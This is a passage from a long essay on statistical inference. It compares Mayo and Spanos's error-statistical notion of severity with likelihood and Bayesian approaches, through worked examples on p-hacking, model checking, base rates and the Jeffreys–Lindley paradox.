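Suppose a researcher uses the lead test, with its standard error of 0.2, and infers that mu exceeds 12.2 whenever that claim has a severity of at least 0.95. The severity reaches 0.95 when the sample mean is 1.645 standard errors above 12.2, or about 12.53. The table gives the probability of a sample mean at least that high for several true values of mu.

| True mu | Probability of inferring that mu > 12.2 |
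|---|---|
| 12.0 | 0.004 |
| 12.2 | 0.05 |
| 12.4 | 0.26 |
| 12.6 | 0.64 |
| 12.8 | 0.91 |
| 13.0 | 0.99 |

If mu is 12.2 or less, the inference is wrong, and the researcher makes it with probability at most 0.05. The further mu is above 12.2, the more likely the researcher is to make the inference. If H0 is that mu is 12.2 and H1 is that it is 12.8, the rule gives strong evidence for H1 with probability 0.05 when H0 is true and 0.91 when H1 is true, as (Conf) requires. If H1 is instead that mu is 12.21, the probability when H1 is true is only about 0.055. No test of this size does better with 100 people, so when the alternatives include values arbitrarily close to 12.2, (Conf) can hold only for those some distance from it.

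Unlike the guarantee for likelihood ratios, this one also holds when the researcher chooses the claim after seeing the data. Suppose that, instead of fixing 12.2 in advance, the researcher makes the strongest claim of this form that has a severity of 0.95, which is that mu is greater than the sample mean minus 0.329. This claim is false only if the sample mean is at least 1.645 standard errors above the true mean, which has a probability of 0.05 whatever mu is. Weaker claims, with lower limits, are true whenever this one is. The researcher has to calculate severity from the sampling plan that was followed, so one who keeps sampling until the result looks good can't use the formula for a fixed sample.

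Someone who accepts Birnbaum's requirement (Conf) can use severity without violating it, at least when mu can take any value. Many worse methods also satisfy (Conf), so this is a modest result.

### Two hypotheses or the whole model

With two simple hypotheses, alpha and beta are single numbers and a report can state both. When H1 is composite, beta has a different value for each member of it. In the lead test it falls from about 0.97 if mu is 12.01 to 0.001 if mu is 13. Pratt pointed out that a complete report would have to give this whole function, and the same for alpha if H0 is composite. He thought such a report would be hard to read as evidence. Severity also gives a different number for each value of mu, but each number belongs to a stated claim, such as that mu is greater than 12.4, so a reader knows which claim it assesses. Pratt wrote in 1976 that theories of inference in which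 power matters are "futuristic, to say the least". Mayo and Spanos quote this and hope "that the future is now".

Covering the whole model also protects against choosing between two bad hypotheses. Error Statistics' *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) says severe testing considers alternatives but is not comparative, since the better of two poorly warranted hypotheses is still poorly warranted. For example, the chemist's reading of 8 favours a mean of 3 over a mean of 0 by nearly 300 million to one, and Birnbaum's scheme counts it as strong evidence for 3. But if the mean can be any number, the claim that it is greater than 3 has a severity of almost 1, so the reading counts against both hypotheses.

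Uchii argues in *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* that we can apply severity to an experiment only if we know all the alternative hypotheses in advance, and that Mayo overlooks this in her analysis of an experiment by the physicist Jean Perrin. Knowing all the alternatives is easy within a statistical model, where they are the other values of mu. It is much harder for a scientific theory, which may have rivals that no one has thought of yet.

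Another drawback is that Mayo and Spanos dismiss tests of one point hypothesis against another as artificial, although some scientific questions have that form. In Birnbaum's example, a geneticist already knows that the last genetic factor lies on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2 and wants to know which.

### Pratt's borderline result

Pratt's criticism of Birnbaum is a good test of whether this matters. In Pratt's example, an observation of 1.555 with a standard error of 1 counts, under Birnbaum's wording, as strong evidence for a mean of 2.96 over a mean of 0, although the likelihood ratio is only 1.25.

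If mu can be any number, severity gives a sensible answer. The claim that mu is greater than 0 has a severity of P(Z ≤ 1.555), or 0.94. The claim that mu is greater than 1.48, halfway between the two means, has a severity of P(Z ≤ 0.075), or 0.53. The claim that mu is greater than 2.96 has a severity of 0.08, and the claim that it is below 2.96 has a severity of 0.92. So we have fairly good evidence that mu is above 0, almost none about whether it is above or below 1.48, and good evidence that it is below 2.96. Reporting these numbers would not mislead a reader in the way that Pratt feared.

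But these claims don't answer Pratt's question of how strongly the result supports 2.96 over 0. If 0 and 2.96 are the only possible values, "greater than 0" and "less than 2.96" contradict each other, as with the chemist's more sensitive meter, yet they pass with severities of 0.94 and 0.92. These severities are 1 minus Pratt's tail areas of 0.06 and 0.08, so his objection to using tail areas applies to them too.

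A more powerful experiment makes the conflict sharper. Pratt imagines testing a mean of 0 against a mean of 5 and observing 2.5. He says this very powerful experiment turned out, by bad luck, to be useless. He is right if mu must be 0 or 5, yet each hypothesis then passes with a severity of 0.994. If mu can be any number, the experiment is useful because it gives a 95% interval from 0.54 to 4.46.

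An error statistician could try to avoid this with S-1, which requires the result to agree with the claim. We might say that a result agrees only with the hypothesis that makes it more probable. Then a result of 2.5 agrees with neither hypothesis, and no claim passes. But a result of 1.555 agrees with 2.96, which makes it 1.25 times as probable as the other hypothesis does. The claim of 2.96 would then pass alone with a severity of 0.94, which is the verdict Pratt objected to.

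So severity meets Pratt's objection in the problems that Mayo and Spanos consider normal, but it changes the question in the problem he posed. The likelihood ratio is the better measure for two simple hypotheses. It also satisfies (Conf) in that case, so error statisticians have less reason to resist it there than in any other.

### Does severity escape the trilemma?

In his trilemma, Birnbaum treats the likelihood and error-probability concepts as both essential to evidence but incompatible. Mayo denies that the likelihood concept is essential, but she keeps the part of it that Cox's example of two instruments made attractive, namely that we should judge a result by the experiment that produced it.

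That part does not conflict with (Conf). Suppose the researcher with Cox's instruments, whose standard deviations are 1 and 1,000, infers that θ is greater than 0 whenever that claim has a severity of at least 0.95 on the instrument used. If θ is 0, each instrument leads to a false inference 5% of the time, so the whole procedure does too. If θ is 3, the precise instrument leads to the correct inference with probability 0.91 and the imprecise one with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.48. Conditioning also makes the severities more informative. A reading of 0 gives the claim that θ is at most 3 a severity of 0.9987 on the precise instrument but only 0.50 on the imprecise one.

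Mayo gives up the rest of the likelihood principle. In her imagined conversation with Birnbaum in the 2016 post, two researchers each have 100 observations and a result two standard errors from 0. The first had planned on 100 observations and has a p-value of about 0.05. The second was sampling until the result reached two standard errors and has a p-value of about 0.3. Their likelihoods are proportional, but the claim that the mean is not 0 has a severity of about 0.95 for the first researcher and 0.7 for the second. Mayo wants any account of conditioning to preserve such differences. She objects that attempts to weaken the conditionality principle, such as Durbin's, may still leave too much of the likelihood principle in place. Birnbaum had made the same objection to Durbin's version in 1970.

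Jinn uses Mayo's criticism of the 1962 proof to conclude that control of error and conditionality can be compatible. This is true of conditionality as Mayo uses it, but only because she gives up sufficiency as Birnbaum defined it.

It is less clear that severity completes the error-probability concept. The instruction to use "the experiment that produced the result" is clear when a coin picks an instrument. But in Evans's example with two rows and two columns, the outcome in row 1, column 1 gives the claim that θ = 1 a severity of 0.75 if we condition on the row, 0.83 if we condition on the column, and 0.92 if we do neither. No one chose a row or a column, so the instruction does not determine which to condition on. Mayo and Spanos think we can settle which repetitions are relevant by asking which error we want to probe, but here the error is the same in all three calculations.

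Mayo (2025) discusses critics who hold that severity should play no part in judging a theory once the experiment is over, and traces the disagreement to the likelihood principle. Pratt would have agreed that the disagreement comes from there. Anyone who accepts Birnbaum's 1962 argument, as Pratt did, can use severity to help plan an experiment but not to measure the evidence it yields.

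## Selective reporting, model checking and larger scientific claims

Every severity calculated so far assumes that the researcher ran only the test described and that the statistical model was right. Both assumptions often fail in real research. For this reason Mayo and Spanos, in *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, present error statistics as an account of a whole inquiry rather than of single tests. They list six kinds of error that an inquiry has to rule out, including mistaking a chance correlation for a genuine one, getting the direction of an effect wrong, assuming a false statistical model, and moving wrongly from a statistical result to a scientific hypothesis. No single test can rule out all six, so the researcher checks for them separately, often with the same data.

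### Reporting only the hit

Suppose a researcher tests twenty colours of jelly bean separately for an effect on acne, each at the 0.05 level, and no colour has any effect. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The researcher finds one, for green, and publishes only that. The psychologist Mark Rubin (2026) uses this example, from a webcomic, in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* to illustrate p-hacking, the practice of running several tests and reporting only the favourable results without correction.

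For an error statistician, the test was the whole procedure of trying twenty colours and publishing whatever was significant. If no colour has any effect, that procedure would find nothing significant only 36% of the time, so the claim that green jelly beans cause acne has a severity of 0.36, not the 0.95 or more that it appears to have from a single test with an alpha of 0.05. If the p-value for green was 0.009, the severity would be 0.83 instead of 0.991, because the probability that at least one of twenty colours with no effect would give a p-value that small is about 0.17. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests, so each colour would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

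Mayo calls practices like this biasing selection effects. Severity requires at least a genuine attempt to rule out the ways a claim could be false. Biasing selection effects occur when people generate or select data or hypotheses in a way that violates this requirement or prevents anyone from checking whether they met it. Other examples are optional stopping and choosing a subgroup of patients after seeing the results. Mayo (2017) blames the many findings that fail to replicate on researchers who do not adjust p-values for selection, not on p-values themselves.

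Auditing is Mayo's term for checking a result for biasing selection effects and for violated assumptions. An auditor might compare the published paper with a plan the researcher filed beforehand and, if the paper reports only one of twenty colours tested, ask for the results for the other nineteen.

Searching is not always harmful. Mayo (2026), in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, gives the example of searching a database for a match with a criminal's DNA. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match and the database holds a million people, the probability of any false match is only about one in a thousand. Mayo also once worked out what kind of car had dented her Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and tested it, but a different kind of fin would almost certainly not have fitted.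 Spanos (2000) likewise uses severity to separate legitimate searching from objectionable data mining in economics.

### Grandmother's shoes

An audit has to cover the statistical model too, because error probabilities calculated from a false model can be badly wrong. Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, says that a false model undermines Bayesian methods as well as frequentist ones.

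Mayo and Spanos (2004), in *Methodology in Practice*, show how to check a model. They imagine an economist who predicts the population of the United States from a "secret variable", x, using annual figures for 1955 to 1989. The economist fits a straight line to population, y, in millions:

y = 167.115 + 1.907x + u.

Here u is the error, the part of the population that the line does not account for. The standard error of the slope is 0.024, so the slope is about 79 standard errors from 0 and the p-value is practically 0. The line accounts for 99.5% of the variation in population. But the standard error is trustworthy only if the errors are independent across years and come from one normal distribution, and the coefficients stay the same over time.

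A misspecification test takes such assumptions as its H0. Mayo and Spanos begin with the runs test, which uses the residuals. These are the differences between the actual populations and the fitted line. For each year we record only whether the residual rose or fell from the year before. A run is an unbroken series of rises or of falls. If the 35 residuals were in random order, we would expect about 23 runs. There were 18, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The runs test does not depend on the regression model being right, but it checks independence and identical distribution together, so it does not show which failed.

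Textbooks often recommend the Durbin–Watson test at this point. It supposes that each year's error may depend on the previous year's:

u(t) = ρ × u(t − 1) + ε(t),

where the new errors ε are independent. H0 is that ρ = 0, and the test rejects it at the 0.02 level. The economist then adopts the new model and estimates ρ as 0.431. A second Durbin–Watson test finds no dependence among the new errors, and the secret variable still looks like an excellent predictor.

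The economist mistakes evidence against independence for evidence of this particular kind of dependence. The test compares ρ = 0 with other values of ρ while keeping every other assumption of the original model. If the population was growing for reasons unrelated to x, neighbouring residuals would also resemble one another, and the test could easily reject H0. The claim that the errors follow the formula therefore has low severity, because the test would probably have rejected H0 even if the formula was false. This is the fallacy of rejection again, with a statistical model in place of a scientific theory. The second Durbin–Watson test does not help, since it had no chance of detecting a trend.

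Mayo and Spanos instead plot both variables against time. Both rise steadily, so their means are not constant. After subtracting the trends, they find cycles in which each year's value resembles those just before it. Once they remove that dependence too, the remainder looks normally distributed. They therefore build a model that includes a time trend and the values of both variables in the previous two years. They check the model's assumptions and find that they hold up.

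| Model | What it allows for | Coefficient of x | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | nothing beyond x | 1.907 | 0.024 |
| "Corrected" line | errors that depend on the previous year's | 1.898 | 0.037 |
| Respecified model | a trend and the previous two years | 0.000 | 0.036 |

In the respecified model, a test of whether x matters in either the current year or the previous two gives a p-value of 0.82. The secret variable x was the number of pairs of shoes owned by Spanos's grandmother. Her collection and the population both grew over the period, which was enough to produce a nearly perfect fit. This is an extreme case of Spanos's (2019) general point in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling* that a good fit is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adequate model.

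Critics object that choosing a model after looking at plots of the data is a form of data mining. Mayo and Spanos reply that checking a model and drawing conclusions from it use different information. In a sample from a normal distribution, for instance, the sample mean and standard deviation contain all the sample's information about the true mean, and the pattern of the standardised residuals is independent of both. Learning that the residuals look random therefore does not change the error probabilities for the mean.

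This is a good answer when the model passes its checks. It is less complete when a researcher has to build a new model, as Mayo and Spanos did when they chose the trend and the number of past years from the same 35 observations they used to test x. They argue that tests with different assumptions can support one another, as George's several scales did. In the shoe example, reusing the data makes little practical difference because the coefficient fell from 79 standard errors to 0.

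### From a coefficient to a theory

An adequate statistical model may still be a poor guide to the scientific question. Spanos and Mayo (2015) argue that statistical and substantive models need different criteria of adequacy. Spanos (2008), in *Philosophy of Econometrics*, illustrates the difference with the economist Henry Moore's 1914 attempt to estimate the demand for corn. Moore related yearly percentage changes in corn production to changes in the price of corn from 1866 to 1911. The slope was negative, as economic theory predicts, and at −0.699 it was more than eight standard errors from 0.

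Spanos finds four possible sources of error between this result and the theory. The model fails its checks for linearity, constant variance and independence, each with a p-value below 0.00002. Averaging prices over a year may have distorted the data. The theory's demand curve describes how much people would intend to buy at each of many possible prices at one time, but Moore's data give only one price and one quantity for each year. Finally, the theory may omit influences that mattered in the market. Spanos recommends settling whether the statistical model is adequate before asking whether the theory is, because otherwise we cannot tell which is at fault.

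Mayo proposes testing larger theories piecemeal, by dividing a big question into smaller ones that can be tested severely with data. One of her favourite cases is the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent position of a star at the Sun's edge by 1.75 seconds of arc, and a Newtonian calculation gave half of that. British astronomers photographed the eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 and the Príncipe photographs gave 1.61. Another set from Sobral gave about 0.9, close to the Newtonian figure, but those images were blurred. The astronomers gave them little weight because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror.

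Some historians have suspected that this was selective reporting, but the astronomers published the unwelcome figure, and their evidence about the mirror did not depend on which theory it helped. A change in the telescope's scale shifts star images more the further they are from the centre of the plate, whereas gravity shifts them most near the Sun. Mayo points out that the same photographs both suggested the explanation for the blurring and tested it, as the dent did with the tail fin.

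The astronomers also asked narrow questions: whether starlight bends near the Sun, by how much, and whether something else, such as the Sun's atmosphere, could be responsible. Good answers to these questions are evidence for the deflection of light but not for all of general relativity, since a rival theory that predicted the same deflection would have passed the same tests.

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, reports an objection by the philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, who argue that if a theory passes only when all its parts pass, each additional part makes the theory less probable, however well each part does. But severity is not the probability that a theory is true. If a theory is false because one of its parts is false, that part would very probably have failed its own test. A theory whose parts each pass with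 a severity of 0.95 therefore passes with a severity of at least 0.95 as far as those parts are concerned. Requiring every part to pass does mean that true theories will often fail. If ten tests are independent and each has a power of 0.8, a true theory passes all ten only about 11% of the time. A more serious limit of piecemeal testing is that it provides no evidence for the parts of a theory that no one has tested.

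### Rubin on preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by publishing a dated plan of its hypotheses and analyses, ideally before they see any data. The psychologist Daniel Lakens and colleagues, appealing to Popper's philosophy, justify the practice by saying that it lets others judge how severe a test was. Rubin agrees that preregistration can do this for severity in Mayo's sense. If a plan lists three tests at the 0.05 level and the paper reports only one, a reader can work out that the probability of at least one false rejection was up to 0.14. The procedure then guarantees a severity of 0.86, not 0.95.

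Rubin denies that preregistration helps with severity in Popper's sense. Popper proposed measuring severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the severity is 9, even if the researcher tried nineteen other hypotheses first. Popper also required a test to be a sincere attempt at refutation, and Mayo thinks that no one who cherry-picks is sincerely trying. Rubin replies that, for Popper, a test is sincere if the predicted result would otherwise be improbable and an accepted rival theory predicts something different. On this reading, sincerity is not a state of mind, and other scientists can judge it from the published report.

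Rubin seems right that Popper's formula gives a hypothesis picked from twenty the same score as one that a researcher stated in advance, but this is also why Mayo found the formula inadequate.

Rubin also argues that preregistration does not help with Mayo's severity if researchers may depart from their plans. Supporters call preregistration "a plan, not a prison", and about three quarters of preregistered studies in the fields he surveys deviated from their plans at least once. For example, a researcher might plan to use Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equal variances, and switch to Welch's test after finding that they don't. Rubin counts both tests as part of the procedure. Because other samples might have led to other changes, he concludes that the number of tests is unknown, and therefore the error rate is too.

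But having several possible tests does not by itself raise the error rate. It rises when the results determine which test is reported, as when the jelly bean researcher chose green because it was significant. If a coin toss chose between two tests that each had an alpha of 0.05, the overall alpha would still be 0.05, as with Cox's two instruments. Choosing a test by how much the groups vary is more like tossing the coin than like picking green. Mayo and Cox make the same distinction. In their example, a researcher who switches to logarithms because the relation is then closer to a straight line needs no correction, but one who switches because the result is more significant does. Rubin fairly points out that one change can have both effects, in which case a reader cannot tell which one motivated it, but a published plan at least shows that a change occurred.

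### Does p-hacking inflate error rates?

The 2026 paper makes the more radical claim that p-hacking, though it inflates error rates on the error-statistical approach, does not inflate them on what Rubin calls the formal inference approach, in which the error rate depends only on the inference that the researcher reports. The figure of 0.64 is the probability of wrongly rejecting the joint hypothesis that no colour of jelly bean has an effect, but the researcher made a claim only about green. If green jelly beans have no effect, the test of green rejects H0 with probability 0.05, however many other colours the researcher tried. Rubin argues that applying 0.64 to green is a fallacy of division, which attributes a property of a group to one of its members. He compares the case to testing twenty athletes for drugs, where picking out the one positive result does not make the test less accurate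 for that athlete.

Rubin does not defend hiding the other nineteen results. If they are evidence that jelly beans are harmless, leaving them out biases the broader claim that jelly beans cause acne. But he treats this bias as a flaw in the scientific argument, which critics can expose by asking why the researcher tested only green. He also attributes the many failed replications to systematic errors that researchers have not recognised, rather than to p-hacking.

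Mayo had answered this kind of argument in 2008. When a researcher searches through many results, she wrote, an impressive one "is common even if all are due to chance", so finding one does little to rule out chance in this case. In her 2026 post she adds that her complaint is about the case at hand, in which the researcher has done a poor job of telling a genuine effect from a spurious one, and not about the long run. She accepts that the search makes no difference on accounts that ignore error probabilities, such as those based on likelihood ratios or Bayes factors.

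Rubin's arithmetic is correct, but 0.05 would be the relevant figure only if green had been the only candidate. Whichever colour was significant would have become the paper's individual hypothesis. The researcher is like Ben, who turned over the ace of diamonds and only then thought of a deck made entirely of aces. The athlete example is convincing mainly because we assume that drug tests rarely err. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of clean athletes, an official who tested twenty clean athletes would have a 64% chance of accusing at least one of them. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, the search would do almost no harm, and Mayo would agree, as she does about DNA searches.

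Mayo's approach is therefore more useful for a reader who wants p-values to guard against chance findings, but it requires information that p-hacked papers leave out. A researcher who keeps trying analyses until one works might have needed two attempts with this sample and thirty with another, so there is no definite number of tests to correct for. Mayo says severity is low in such cases "because we don't have a clue how to compute it". Rubin objects that this also applies to researchers who explore their data openly and report everything they tried. This is a real drawback of Mayo's view, because such researchers often cannot get a valid p-value for what they found until they test it on new data.

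## Bayesian accounts: base rates and Bayes factors

Rubin and Mayo disagree about which error rate applies to a selected result, but both think error rates matter. Many Bayesians think an error rate isn't enough to determine how strongly to believe a claim, because that also depends on how probable the claim was before the data. The philosopher Colin Howson used this argument against severity in 1997, a year after Mayo's first book on it.

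### Joan's positive test

In Howson's example, one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a test for it is positive for everyone who has it and for 5% of those who do not. Joan, picked at random, tests positive. The result agrees with the claim that she has the disease, and if the claim were false, the test would have been negative with probability 0.95. The claim therefore seems to pass with a severity of 0.95.

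If 100,000 people take the test, all 100 who have the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who do not. Only 100 of the 5,095 positive results, about 2%, come from people with the disease. Howson wrote that anyone who infers the disease from a positive result "will be wrong nearly all the time", and he called Mayo's account "demonstrably unsound". He accused it of the base-rate fallacy, which is judging how probable a hypothesis is by how well it predicts the evidence, while ignoring how often such hypotheses are true.

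Mayo answers that frequentists would not use a significance test here. If someone picks Joan at random from this population, then 0.001 is a real frequency, and frequentists accept using real frequencies in Bayes' theorem. They developed tests for hypotheses that have no such frequency. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, finds the same distinction in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks, and concludes that Howson misunderstood the theory. Howson had anticipated Mayo's answer and thought it irrelevant, because the example meets her conditions for a severe test whether or not she would run one. Dethier compares this objection to calling logic unsound because of what it implies for strings of symbols that are not sentences.

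Spanos (2010), in *Is Frequentist Testing Vulnerable to the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, goes further and argues that "Joan has the disease" describes an event and is not a statistical hypothesis. A proper hypothesis would make a claim about an unknown feature of the population, for instance that at most 5% of the people who test positive have the disease. Testing it would take data on a great many people, and Joan is a single observation. The population figures are all known already, so the 2% is deduced from them and adds no new information about the population. If Joan asked for the test because she felt ill, she is not a random draw, and the model does not cover her.

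This excludes too much, because Mayo and Spanos introduced severity with claims about one student's knowledge and one man's weight, which are not hypotheses about populations either. Mayo's own answer is better because it excludes only cases where a real frequency supplies the prior. Even so, the wording of S-1 and S-2 does not exclude Joan's case.

A simpler reply is to accept that the claim passes with a severity of 0.95 and is probably false, since severity is not the probability that a claim is true. The positive result is 20 times as probable if Joan has the disease as if she does not. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and a value between 10 and 30 is strong evidence on a scale adapted from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, which Mayo reproduces. The result raised the probability of disease from 0.1% to only 2%, so a Bayesian who measures evidence by the Bayes factor must also say that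 there is strong evidence for something that is 98% likely to be false.

### Isaac from Fewready

The philosopher Peter Achinstein makes a subtler version of the objection. He argues that we want evidence to give us a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that passing a severe test is not a good enough reason, even if frequentists commit no fallacy.

Dethier finds an answer in the theory of knowledge. A person with one ticket in a lottery of 10,000 can be 99.99% sure that it has lost. Many philosophers still deny that she knows this, because she would believe the same thing if the ticket had won. On their view, high probability is not enough for knowledge, and the belief must also track the truth. Error probabilities measure how well a method tracks the truth, since they give the chance that it would reach the same conclusion if that conclusion were false. Dethier thinks Achinstein therefore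 needs an argument that only the posterior matters, and finds no such argument.

Mayo has her own example, which Dethier retells. Isaac lives in a town called Fewready, where poverty and poor schools have left only one resident in 1,000 ready for college. He passes a readiness test that has a 5% chance of passing someone who isn't ready and a 5% chance of failing someone who is. The claim that he is ready has a severity of 0.95. If we use the town's rate as the prior, the probability that he is ready is 0.019. For a student with the same result from a town where half the residents are ready, the probability is 0.95. Isaac would have to pass three independent tests of this kind before he was more likely than not to be ready.

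Mayo objects that the town's rate gives little information about Isaac, while the test result is about him. Dethier adds that a home address in the United States is often a good proxy for race, so a prior based on the town could carry past discrimination into a college's decision.

Dethier still does not find the example decisive. A subjective Bayesian is free to give Isaac some other prior. Bayesians who think of statistics as a kind of logic will reply that a bad prior, like a false premise, leads to a bad conclusion through no fault of the logic. Readers who see statistics as a set of tools may accept that Mayo has found a case that calls for the frequentist tool, but will want to know how common such cases are. Dethier concludes that examples about base rates do not settle the dispute for either side, and he asks philosophers to stop accusing frequentists of the fallacy.

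The example depends on doubt about whether the town's rate applies to the students who take the test. If 1,000 typical residents of Fewready took it, about 51 would pass, and about 50 of those would not be ready. A college that admitted everyone who passed would be making a mistake. If only ambitious students take the test, the rate of readiness among them may be much higher, and a sensible Bayesian would use that rate.

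### Three standard errors from one fifth

Joan's case has an agreed prior, but most scientific hypotheses do not, so a Bayesian has to supply one. Spanos (2019), in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, works through an example by the statistician Mervyn Stone in which the choice of prior seems to reverse the conclusion of a significance test.

A laboratory records 527,135 particle collisions, each of type A or type B. A theory predicts that the proportion of type A, θ, is exactly 0.2. This is the hypothesis H0, and the alternative, H1, is that θ has some other value. The laboratory counts 106,298 collisions of type A, a proportion of 0.20165. That is 3.0 standard errors above 0.2, and the two-sided p-value is 0.0027. A Bayesian who spreads the prior under H1 evenly from 0 to 1 gets a Bayes factor of 8.1 in favour of H0. If the two hypotheses had equal prior probabilities, the posterior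 probability of H0 is 0.89.

We can see why by calculating the probability of the observed count under each hypothesis. With the even prior, H1 makes every count from 0 to 527,135 equally probable, so the observed count has a probability of 1 in 527,136, or about 0.0000019. Under H0 its probability is about 0.0000154, eight times as large. H1 includes the best-fitting value, 0.20165, under which the observed count is 89 times as probable as under 0.2. But the probability under H1 is an average over all its values, including values such as 0.5 and 0.9 that fit very badly. Only the values between about 0.1996 and 0.2037 fit better than this average, and they have 0.4% of the prior probability.

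Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives a formula for the simplest general case. Suppose we take n readings from a normal distribution, and that the prior for the mean under H1 is a normal distribution centred on the value in H0, with the same standard deviation as a single reading. If the sample mean is t standard errors from H0, the Bayes factor in favour of H0 is

√(1 + n) × exp(−n t² / (2(1 + n))).

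For a fixed t, the second factor hardly changes once n is large, but the first keeps growing. All the results in the table are just significant at the 0.05 level.

| Readings | Standard errors from H0 | p-value | Bayes factor for H0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 16,818 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.96 | 0.05 | 147 |

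When a 95% confidence interval from 16,818 readings just excludes H0, a Bayesian who began with even odds gives H0 a probability of 0.95. Lindley drew attention to this conflict in 1957, and it became known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Jeffreys had seen it in the 1930s. According to *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, a post introducing a paper by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Alexander Ly, he concluded that it is a mistake to reject H0 at a constant multiple of the standard error. Cousins (2013) notes in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* that spreading the prior for H0 over a small interval, instead of putting it on a single point, changes the result little.

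### Severity in the collision data

Spanos asks how large a departure from H0 the collision data support, as he and Mayo did with large samples in the lead test. He calculates the severity of several claims about θ.

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| θ is above 0.2 | 0.999 |
| θ is above 0.201 | 0.88 |
| θ is above 0.2015 | 0.61 |
| θ is above 0.202 | 0.26 |
| θ is above 0.2025 | 0.06 |

The data are good evidence that θ exceeds 0.2 and fairly good evidence that it exceeds 0.201, but poor evidence that it exceeds 0.202. If we require a severity of 0.9, we can infer that θ exceeds 0.20095. Physicists would have to judge whether an excess of 0.001 matters.

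In *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?* (2013), Spanos accuses Bayesians of a fallacy of acceptance. The Bayes factor for 0.2 against all other values is 8, but every value between 0.1996 and 0.2037 also has a Bayes factor above 1 when tested the same way. For 0.20165 the factor is 722. A Bayes factor of 8 is therefore weak support for 0.2 in particular.

Robert replies that 0.2 differs from its neighbours because a theory singled it out before anyone saw the data, which is why the laboratory ran the test, while no theory predicted 0.20165. This is a strong reply, and error statisticians should take it seriously, since Mayo warns against choosing a hypothesis because it fits the data best.

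Robert also denies that the two approaches increasingly disagree as data accumulate. The table above holds t at 1.96 while n grows, but in real data t keeps fluctuating around 0 if H0 is true and grows without limit if H0 is false. When H0 is false, the p-value and the Bayes factor therefore both come to reject it. In the collision example, four times as many collisions with the same proportion of type A would give a Bayes factor of more than 40,000 against H0. Spanos similarly observes that a sample mean that stays 1.96 standard errors from H0 while the standard error shrinks must be converging on H0, but he treats this as a reason to distrust Lindley's result.

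Robert sees vague priors as the real problem. If we make the prior under H1 wide enough, the Bayes factor will favour H0 whatever the data are. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, objects that Robert's earlier account in these terms misdescribes the paradox, but the effect occurs whatever we call it, as Stone's example shows. Suppose a physicist thinks that, if the theory is wrong, θ still lies between 0.1 and 0.3, with every value equally probable. The Bayes factor for H0 then falls from 8.1 to 1.6. If the range is 0.19 to 0.21, the data favour H1 by about 6 to 1.

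The even prior from 0 to 1 therefore described a physicist's expectations poorly, and much of the conflict comes from that choice. But the physicist has to narrow the range before seeing the data. Stone remarked that a Bayesian who withdrew the even prior after seeing them would be confessing that "his Bayesianity does not have a bedrock quality".

Mayo objects that such priors hide departures from H0. With this many collisions and the even prior, the Bayes factor favours the alternative over H0 only when the observed proportion is about 3.6 standard errors from 0.2. If θ were 0.201, that would happen less than 4% of the time, so the analysis would nearly always favour a false H0. In return, it would go against a true H0 only about three times in 10,000. Neyman and Pearson would recognise this as a choice between alpha and beta, and Robert points out that their theory also recommends a smaller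 alpha in larger samples. Making that choice through a default prior, without checking what it implies for beta, is objectionable.

### Severity as risky prediction

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept Popper's view that theories should face severe tests and offer a Bayesian account of what makes a test severe. They agree with Mayo that, given the data, the Bayes factor does not depend on how the researcher collected them. In their account, severity depends on choices made before the data are collected, namely the hypotheses and the design of the experiment.

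They start from Popper's idea that we learn more when a risky prediction succeeds than when a safe one does. In an example from Paul Meehl, one theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another that it will rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a month of 30 days, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days fit the first theory and only one fits the second.

Bayes factors automatically reward this kind of precision. Suppose that veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder receive either psychotherapy (A) or psychotherapy with the drug MDMA (B). A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of A below 0.5 and that of B above 0.5, which allows a quarter of all possible pairs of rates. A specific hypothesis puts A between 0.2 and 0.3 and B between 0.7 and 0.8, which allows 1% of them. Compared with a model that treats all pairs as equally probable, the Bayes factor for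 a hypothesis is the share of the posterior inside its region divided by the share of the prior inside it. Because the posterior share cannot exceed 1, the Bayes factor is at most 4 for the vague hypothesis and 100 for the specific one.

| Data in each group | Bayes factor, vague hypothesis | Bayes factor, specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 patients (1 success with A, 3 with B) | 2.6 | 4.4 |
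| 20 patients (5 successes with A, 15 with B) | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The specific hypothesis gains more support from eight patients than the vague one does from 40, and it loses more when it is wrong. To measure how severe a test is, van Dongen and colleagues average the absolute value of the log Bayes factor over all the results the experiment could give. This average is the amount of evidence, for or against, that a researcher can expect. With 20 patients per group, it is 6.32 for the specific hypothesis and 3.14 for the vague one.

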